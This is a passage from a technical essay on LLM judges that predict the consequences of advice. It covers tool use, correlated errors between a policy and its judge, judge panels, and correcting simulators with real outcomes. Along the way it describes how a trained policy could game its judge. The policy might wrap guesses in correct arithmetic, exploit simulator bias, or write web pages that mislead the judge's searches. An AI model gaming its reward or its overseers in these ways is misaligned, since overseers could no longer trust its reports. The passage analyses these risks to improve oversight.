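A judge can copy a figure correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, for example by treating a group's risk as a forecast for one person. In the invented figures used earlier for the woman with atrial fibrillation, about 6.1 in 100 patients like her have a stroke within a year if they stop the anticoagulant, compared with 2.4 in 100 if they continue. Most patients avoid a stroke either way, so a simulator that writes the most likely story for each option will predict no stroke in either case and fewer bruises if she stops. The judge will then approve the advice to stop. Each story is a reasonable guess about her, but comparing them leaves out the 3.7 extra strokes per 100 patients who stop.

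Sampling one rollout at random for each option is hardly better. In about 92% of such pairs, either both rollouts include a stroke or neither does, so the bruises decide the verdict. To detect the difference, the judge needs many rollouts. If p₀ is the risk without the drug and p₁ the risk with it, the difference is twice its standard error when the number of rollouts per option is

N = 4 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

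which is about 240 here. It is much simpler to put the two risks directly into the score, and to use the story only for consequences that the risks don't cover.

Leaving out the time period also changes the meaning of a risk. A constant yearly risk of 6.1% becomes about 27% over five years (1 − 0.939⁵). A judge that writes "a 6% risk of stroke" about a decision that will last five years understates the risk by a factor of more than four, although the number matches the calculator's output.

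### Rewarding correct use of a calculator

Training could in principle teach a model to use the results it receives properly. *ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems as a series of labelled steps, such as planning, calling a calculator, verifying and answering. A program runs each calculation and inserts the result into the record, so the model never has to write it itself.

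The models first learned to imitate worked solutions in this format. Reinforcement learning then gave each attempt the reward

R = 2 × outcome + 1 × tool use + 0.5 × process + 0.25 × similarity − length penalty

where the outcome is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The tool-use score mainly checks that the recorded result matches what the calculator gives for the expression. The process score covers format and length, and similarity to the worked solution counts only if the answer is right or the tool use is good enough.

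With the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon-H1R-7B, accuracy on a set of school-level word problems rose from 77.4% to 86.0%. Dixit and colleagues also recorded where each solution first went wrong. The figures are percentages of all problems.

| First error | Original model | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 79.1 | 86.0 |
| Understanding the problem or planning | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.8 |
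| Calling the calculator or handling its output | 4.9 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| After a correct calculator result | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

Most of the gain came from better planning. Errors after a correct result fell only from 5.2% to 4.9% during reinforcement learning, and their share of all remaining errors rose from 25% to 35%. (The 5.4% for the original model is hard to interpret, because that model never called the calculator.)

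The reward may explain why these errors persisted. It checks the calculator's record and the final answer, but not whether the sentences in between describe the result correctly. It also gives credit for including a verification step without checking its content. Dixit and colleagues warn that a well-structured solution can still use a correct result wrongly.

In mathematics, the outcome reward catches many misused results indirectly, since they usually lead to a wrong answer. A consequence judge has no known outcome to reward, so its developer would need to directly reward agreement between the text and the record, for example with a program that checks that every figure in the text appears in the record. The program would catch "$5,000" where the calculator returned $14,300, but it would miss "The household will save $14,300", because the figure is right and only the condition is missing.

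### Filling in figures by template

A developer can also have a program insert the figures instead of the model. The model writes a sentence with a gap for the number, and the program fills the gap from the record. The calculator's designers can go further and write the whole sentence, including its conditions, such as "If the household stops using its cards, the loan saves [total saving] over the life of the debt". The model then chooses which sentences to include, but can't change the digits or drop the condition.

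This should prevent copying errors and many overstatements, but the model can still pick the wrong sentence or contradict the right one in the next line. ARCHER is indirect evidence of this, because its program copies each result into the record exactly and the models still misused some of them.

Templates also pass on every faulty result. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, models sometimes gave the correct answer despite a wrong number from the code interpreter. A template would have prevented those corrections. Templates still seem worthwhile for a loan calculator or a tax engine, where the program is much more reliable than the model. They are a poor choice for search results, and they do nothing about wrong inputs to a calculator.

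### Unsupported sentences beside a correct figure

In the household's case, the verdict depends on the claim that a single payment will keep the household from using its cards, but no tool produced that claim. It comes right after the $14,300 figure, which anyone can confirm. A reader who checks that figure and finds it correct may then trust the claim about behaviour too.

When a language model works without tools, this inference is partly justified, because a model that gets a hard figure right is probably more capable in general. Suppose that half of all simulators are strong and half are weak. Strong ones are right about people's behaviour 90% of the time and weak ones 50% of the time, so a reader should put the claim about the cards at 70%. Suppose also that, without a calculator, strong simulators get the saving right 95% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time. A correct figure then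 raises the probability that the simulator is strong to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%

and the probability that the claim about behaviour is right to about 78%. With a calculator, both kinds of simulator get the figure right almost every time. The figure no longer helps to tell them apart, and the reader should stay at 70%. The numbers are invented, but the point is general. Once a tool supplies the figures, correct figures are no longer evidence that the rest of the text is reliable.

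It is less clear whether models make this mistake. In one condition of their sub-agent experiment, Yang and colleagues kept all the true claims in a summary and added a false one. On average, the models carried 27.3% of these false claims into their own final summaries, ranging from 11.4% for Gemma-4-31B to 53.4% for the smaller Gemma-4-12B. False claims can therefore spread alongside true ones, but the experiment doesn't show that the true claims helped, because no condition presented the false claim alone.

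The same study gives some evidence on whether a respectable source makes a false answer more persuasive. The researchers labelled the altered search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told the models to consider the label. Average adoption of the false answers was 72.4% for Wikipedia, 72.2% for Reuters, 72.0% for Reddit and 71.1% for X, compared with 75.4% without labels or this instruction. The Reuters label therefore made a false answer hardly more persuasive than the Reddit label did. This is only mildly reassuring, since the models accepted most of the false answers whatever the label.

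A researcher could easily test a consequence judge by having it score the same unsupported prediction with and without a correct but irrelevant calculation beside it. If the calculation raised the score, a policy trained on that judge could learn to surround its guesses with correct arithmetic.

### Checking whether the conclusion follows

A separate model can also audit unsupported conclusions. *DeReAct*, by Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), does this for agents that answer questions or repair software. One model does the task, and a second, the critic, checks each action before it runs. A third, the context manager, rewrites the record after every action, keeping only facts that the tools' results support and discarding the first model's unverified reasoning. The context manager accepts the first model's final answer only if the record contains enough evidence for it.

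Results without such a check show why it is needed. Vohra and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 as an ordinary agent on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require research and tools. A separate judge, which didn't know the right answers, found complete evidence in 61.3% of the agent's records and found that the agent admitted guessing in 21.0%. A fifth of the correct answers lacked complete evidence. Each final answer is a short phrase, so a guess after many searches looks the same as an answer the agent found.

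With *DeReAct*, the share of records with complete evidence rose to 69.7% and admitted guessing dropped to 15.1%. Accuracy improved much less, especially for the stronger models.

| Main model | Ordinary agent | *DeReAct* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | +6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | +1.0 |

Only the gain for Qwen3-Coder-480B was statistically significant. With Opus, the average cost of a run rose from $1.70 to $4.85. A developer who cares only about the share of right answers might not pay the difference. Better evidence matters more for a consequence judge, because years pass before anyone can check its verdict against the outcome.

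A weak auditor can discard good conclusions, just as a model can ignore a correct calculation. When the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as context manager for Opus, it rejected 95.9% of proposed answers and accuracy fell by 5 points. With Opus in that role and the same settings, the rejection rate was 55.7% and accuracy rose by the 1.0 point shown in the table. Even then, another model judged the final check to be poor in 16% of sampled records. With the same setup, the rate was 3% for software repair, where the agent can run tests. Vohra and colleagues suggest that it is harder to confirm that a task is complete when there is nothing to run, and predictions about people's lives are even harder to test.

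The rule would also need to change before a consequence judge could use it. No tool can check some statements, such as whether the household will stay off its cards, so an auditor that waits for full support would reject every complete prediction. Something similar may have happened with Qwen3-Coder-480B. At least 1 in 20 of its runs reached the 1,000-step limit, and the average cost rose from 2 cents to $3.67.

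A more workable rule is to require the judge to cite the record entry that supports each sentence, and to mark any sentence without one as an estimate. In the household example, the $14,300 and its condition would have supporting entries. The claim that a single payment will keep the household from using its credit cards would be marked as an estimate, so readers could see that the verdict depends on one.

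## Do outside tools make the judge independent of the model it judges?

The chatbot and the judge are both language models that learned about borrowers from much the same text, so the judge may accept the chatbot's claim that a single payment will keep the household off its cards. A calculator doesn't change what either model learned from that text.

A judge can depend on the policy through influence, when something the policy writes changes the prediction or the score. The judge can also depend on the policy through shared mistakes, when it would make the same error without reading the policy's answer. The theory behind hindsight simulation deals with influence.

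### Keeping the policy's words away from the simulator

The foresight and hindsight values in *RLHS* differ in whose beliefs about the world they use:

foresight value = average of U over s ~ b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U over s ~ P(s | w)

U is the customer's utility and s is a possible state of the world after the conversation. The customer's beliefs b depend on z, their state of mind, which the chatbot can change with a false claim. The simulator's predictions P depend on w, the information in its prompt, which the chatbot can't change if developers leave the conversation out. The simulator may be wrong about a television, but its error doesn't depend on what the chatbot says, so a false claim earns no extra reward. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulator is the chatbot's own model.

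The conversation can still affect the outcome through the customer's decision, as it should. In the formal model, the customer's behavior depends on z, but the consequences of each action don't. A useful warning can therefore get credit for changing what the customer does. In practice the separation is incomplete. The evaluator that picks the better store still reads both conversations, so the chatbot's wording can affect the score even though it can't change the simulated outcome of a given action.

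When Liang and colleagues used the policy's own model as the simulator, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, so removing the policy's influence accounts for most of the improvement in this marketplace. However, the satisfaction rating rose from 0.41 to 0.49 while utility fell. A policy and simulator with the same blind spots would produce that pattern, but so would a less accurate simulator, and the experiment changed both the shared blind spots and the simulator's accuracy at once.

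The marketplace is also a poor test for shared mistakes, because the product listing fixes every outcome. With a loan, though, the policy and the simulator may both underestimate how often borrowers run up their card balances again. The policy will then recommend the loan and the simulator will predict that it works, even if neither has access to the other's text.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose that every claim is either true or false, and that the policy and the judge each get 20% of claims wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge misses 20% of the policy's mistakes. The correlation ρ between their errors is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both models err on exactly the same claims. If both have error rate e, the judge misses a share of the policy's mistakes equal to

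e + ρ(1 − e)

If the policy and the judge each get 20% of claims wrong (e = 0.2) and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the judge also gets wrong 60% of the claims the policy gets wrong. The correlated judge looks better than it is because it agrees with the policy on 84% of claims, compared with 68% for an independent judge of the same accuracy. But when the correlated pair agree, they are right only 86% of the time, compared with 94% for the independent pair.

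A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for strong models, at least on standard tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared mistakes, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

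Models from the same company or with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models. Choosing a judge from another company only partly solves this problem. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

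Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. This suggests that a policy in training may stop being rewarded for improvements once it is more accurate than its judge.

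Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with a variant of Cohen's κ. It compares two models' agreement, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the small Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model was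 more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

The same study compared 130 models and found that those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. It also found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two made less similar mistakes. If that carries over to consequence judges, a judge that resembles the policy would be worse for both evaluating and training it.

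### Does a panel of judges help?

Developers sometimes hope to cancel individual errors by letting several judges vote. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However many judges vote, this can't exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They judged 1,000 sentence pairs, each already labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer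 than one such item. People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may reflect a reading that all the models prefer, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

Newer models are more accurate and, in the best comparison, even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several groups of judges choose between two answers. The table shows results on the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

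| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from three companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, with an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, one of them would miss about 60% of another's mistakes.

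The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, which suggests using a weaker but different model as the judge. By the same kind of calculation, an open-weight judge that errs on 34% of pairs would miss about 45% of a frontier model's mistakes, while another frontier model would miss 60%. But the open-weight judge would also reject about a third of the frontier model's correct answers, compared with 3.5% for the other frontier model. Most developers would not accept that many false alarms from a single judge.

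None of these tests involved predicting what happens to people, and most compared judges with each other instead of with a policy. The correlation for consequence judges could be lower or higher, but it is probably not close to zero, because the models learned about landlords, borrowers and patients from overlapping sources too.

### The case for tools

A tool helps because its errors come from a different source than the model's. A loan calculator returns the same number for the same figures, no matter who enters them or how persuasively the policy argued. Any error comes from its code, not from the text the policy was trained on.

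Suppose that the judge in the example above has a tool that settles half of the claims, with a 5% error rate that is independent of the policy's errors. The judge now misses

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%

of the policy's mistakes. The next table varies the assumptions.

| Judge | Policy's mistakes missed |
|---|---|
| Correlation 0.5, no tool | 60% |
| Correlation 0.5, tool settles half the claims | 32.5% |
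| Correlation 0.5, tool settles nine claims in ten | 10.5% |
| Independent errors, no tool | 20% |
| Independent errors, tool settles half the claims | 12.5% |

The tool nearly halves the number of mistakes the judge misses, but a truly independent judge with no tool would miss even fewer. Out of 100 claims, the policy makes 20 mistakes, and the judge with the tool misses 6.5 of them. Six of those are in the half of the claims that the tool can't check. A policy trained on the verdicts would learn to be accurate about loan payments but would get little training signal to be accurate about borrowers.

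Experiments suggest that tools correct more answers than they make wrong, at least on questions with known answers. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning about images, eleven models used web search, and ten of them could also run code. The study attributes 708 corrected answers and 250 newly wrong ones to the tools.

Search alone can help much less. *NoteVQA* (2026) took questions about images from online communities and gave them to Qwen3.5-397B with and without retrieval.

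| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 62 | 28 |
| Wrong without retrieval | 33 | 129 |

From these counts, the correlation between the model's errors with and without retrieval is about 0.48. If the model without retrieval were the policy and the same model with retrieval were the judge, the judge would also be wrong on 129 of the policy's 162 mistakes, or 80%. It might still reject some of those answers, because its own wrong answer could differ from the policy's. But retrieval clearly didn't make the judge's errors independent of the policy's.

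### How dependence returns

The 5% error rate in the example is independent of the policy only if nothing from the policy reaches the tool. The policy's mistakes reach it most directly when the judge copies a fact from the policy's answer. Suppose the chatbot tells the household that the loan's rate is 11%, but the rate in the lender's document is 24%. At 11%, the calculator shows a saving of $14,300. At 24%, the payment is about $598 a month, and the loan costs about $4,650 more than paying the same amount towards the cards. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. If a quarter of the policy's checkable mistakes reach the tool as inputs, and the tool therefore confirms them, the judge in the example misses 44% of all mistakes instead of 32.5%.

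Taking the rate from a document removes the policy's influence on it, but the calculation is then only as accurate as the search result. Żywot and colleagues describe a case in which a model could already give the correct value of an identifier, but its search agent returned a wrong one and its code agent used that to compute the final answer.

The judge can also make a mistake when it chooses a query or calculator. The woman with atrial fibrillation asked about bruising, and the chatbot answered that question. A judge that follows the conversation may calculate a bleeding score, find a low risk, and never calculate the stroke score. Hiding the chatbot's answer wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a similar model may overlook the stroke risk on its own. The failures in *NoteVQA* fit this explanation. Runs in which retrieval spoiled a correct answer used about as many searches as runs in which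 it corrected a wrong one (averages of 7.11 and 6.91), and *NoteVQA* suggests that models keep searching in a wrong direction once they have started.

If the policy and the judge search the same web, an error on a popular page can mislead both. The judge will then confirm the policy's mistake and cite a source for it. The risk is greater when the policy can write to the collection that the judge searches. Chatbots usually can't, but agents that publish pages, edit a company wiki or save files in a shared folder can. Lu and Zhang's fabricated news articles shifted forecasts this way. This could happen in training without the policy intending it. If pages it happened to write raised its reward, training would favour writing more of them. Having the judge search only a copy of the collection made before the policy started work prevents this, although errors already in the collection remain.

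The judge also has to interpret what the tool returns, and different systems can misread the same text in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate kind of judge that scores answers against set criteria. The language models made nearly all the same errors that one decision model had made with high confidence, even when they were told to pay attention to scope and negation. The study did not establish whether the cause was literal reading, unstated scoring conventions, similar training or disagreement among the human raters. For a consequence judge, replacing the language model with another kind of learned judge may not remove these misreadings.

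Finally, the residual has no tool at all. Whatever correlation the two models have without tools applies there in full.

### Testing for dependence

Developers can test for each of these routes by changing one part of the system and leaving the rest alone.

Researchers can replace the judge and keep the tools. *User as Code* (2026), a study of memory systems for personal assistants, had Claude Opus 4.7 judge every answer again because Gemini 3 Flash had both written and judged the answers. The two judges ranked the systems in the same order on both benchmarks, and on one benchmark their κ ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 across the systems. This is good evidence that Gemini's verdicts didn't favour one memory system over another, but the judges could still share mistakes, which would raise their agreement. Gemini could also have been generally lenient towards its own answers without changing the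 ranking, because it wrote the answers for every system.

People are a better replacement judge when they can do the task. Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shopping conversations, and the majority chose the same store as Llama-3.1-70B in all ten. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the test did not measure the accuracy of the simulated outcomes.

A developer can test whether a verdict depends on a particular source by keeping the judge and swapping the tools, for example by running the same case through two tax engines or through two search services that index different collections. If the verdict changes, it depended on something particular to one source. The judge is probably not using the tool's output if the verdict never changes, even when the tool returns a very different number.

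A third test hides the policy's text from the simulator and gives it only the action, such as "the household takes a 60-month loan at 11%". The developer compares the resulting verdict with the one the simulator gives after reading the whole answer. A large difference suggests that the wording influenced the verdict. The developer has to include in the action any parts of the answer that change what someone does, such as advice to close the cards after taking the loan, or the test will penalise useful advice. The test detects only the influence of the text. A simulator that shares the policy's beliefs will pass because it will give the same verdict with and without the text.

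The developer can also alter a premise, for example by changing the loan's rate from 11% to 9% in the chatbot's answer but not in the lender's document. An independent judge would still enter 11% into the calculator. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) provides a model for such a test. Its agents answered questions with no hint, a wrong hint or a correct hint, given by either the user or the assistant, over 6,000 runs. In further conditions, the researchers placed the page with the answer first in the search results, where the agent still had to open it, or put a decisive passage into the agent's instructions. Comparing these conditions can distinguish an agent that never finds the evidence from one that has it but keeps to the wrong hint.

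To detect shared mistakes, the developer needs cases with known outcomes. The developer should measure the share of the model's mistakes that the judge approves, separately for claims that a tool settled and claims that no tool settled. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each pair of judge and model against true answers, because a judge's error rate on one model may not hold for another.

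### Correcting the judge with real outcomes

Even a judge that the policy can't influence makes errors, and training tends to teach the policy to exploit them. The argument in *RLHS* covers what the policy says about an action, but not which action it recommends. If a simulator wrongly predicts that one type of loan will work well, the policy can earn more reward by recommending that loan to everyone, without making any false claims about it.

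Chance alone can produce this effect. Suppose eight pieces of advice are equally good, and the simulator's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2,000. On average, the simulator will overrate the piece with the highest estimate by about $2,850, and training reinforces that piece.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, published in October 2026, measured this problem and a remedy for it. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to the way a small language model is trained, and GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each change will help. The policy and the simulator come from different companies, and the simulator's parameters stay fixed. The paper splits the real reward into two parts:

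real reward = predicted reward + prediction bias

Training raises the predicted reward without any information about the bias, so the prediction can improve while the real result gets worse. Testing every proposal would have removed the bias, but the paper estimates that a full training run would need 25,600 tests, costing more than $16 million.

The researchers gave the simulator the results of 100 real experiments at the start. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, they ran some of the current policy's proposals that the simulator had rated highest, and added the results to its input. By step 96, the system had used 200 real experiments. They also continued training to step 128 with a fourth round of added results, and compared this with a version whose simulator kept only the first 100 results.

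| Measure on new tasks | Records never updated | Records updated |
|---|---|---|
| Match between predicted and real rewards (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | fell from 0.69 to −0.42 | stayed between 0.50 and 0.71 |
| Pairs of proposals ranked correctly | fell from 72% to 37% | stayed between 61% and 69% |
| Overestimate of the reward at step 96 | about 2.0 | 0.85 |

Without updates, the simulator began well but ended up worse than a coin toss at choosing between two proposals. One published example shows how this happened. The simulator predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from a change to the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the model's parameters. The real result was a loss of 1.46. Without updates, the share of proposals with this change, for one family of models, rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the version with updates, the first round of real experiments included the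 change, and its share fell to 8%.

Running the highest-rated proposals led to an average real improvement of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of prediction error) on held-out tasks, compared with 10.84 for running a random selection. Training is about to reinforce the highest-rated proposals, so errors in their ratings do the most damage. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen outcomes can keep a simulator useful during training, though the simulator still ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly.

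The method would also work for some kinds of advice. A developer could ask people who received the judge's highest-rated advice what happened, then add their answers to the simulator's input. For the household, the most useful early result would be its card balance a few months after taking the loan. A training experiment has a reference run for comparison, but the balance shows only what happened with the loan, so the developer would also need a randomly chosen comparison group. Correction would also be slow, because if each outcome took a year to arrive, three rounds would take three years.
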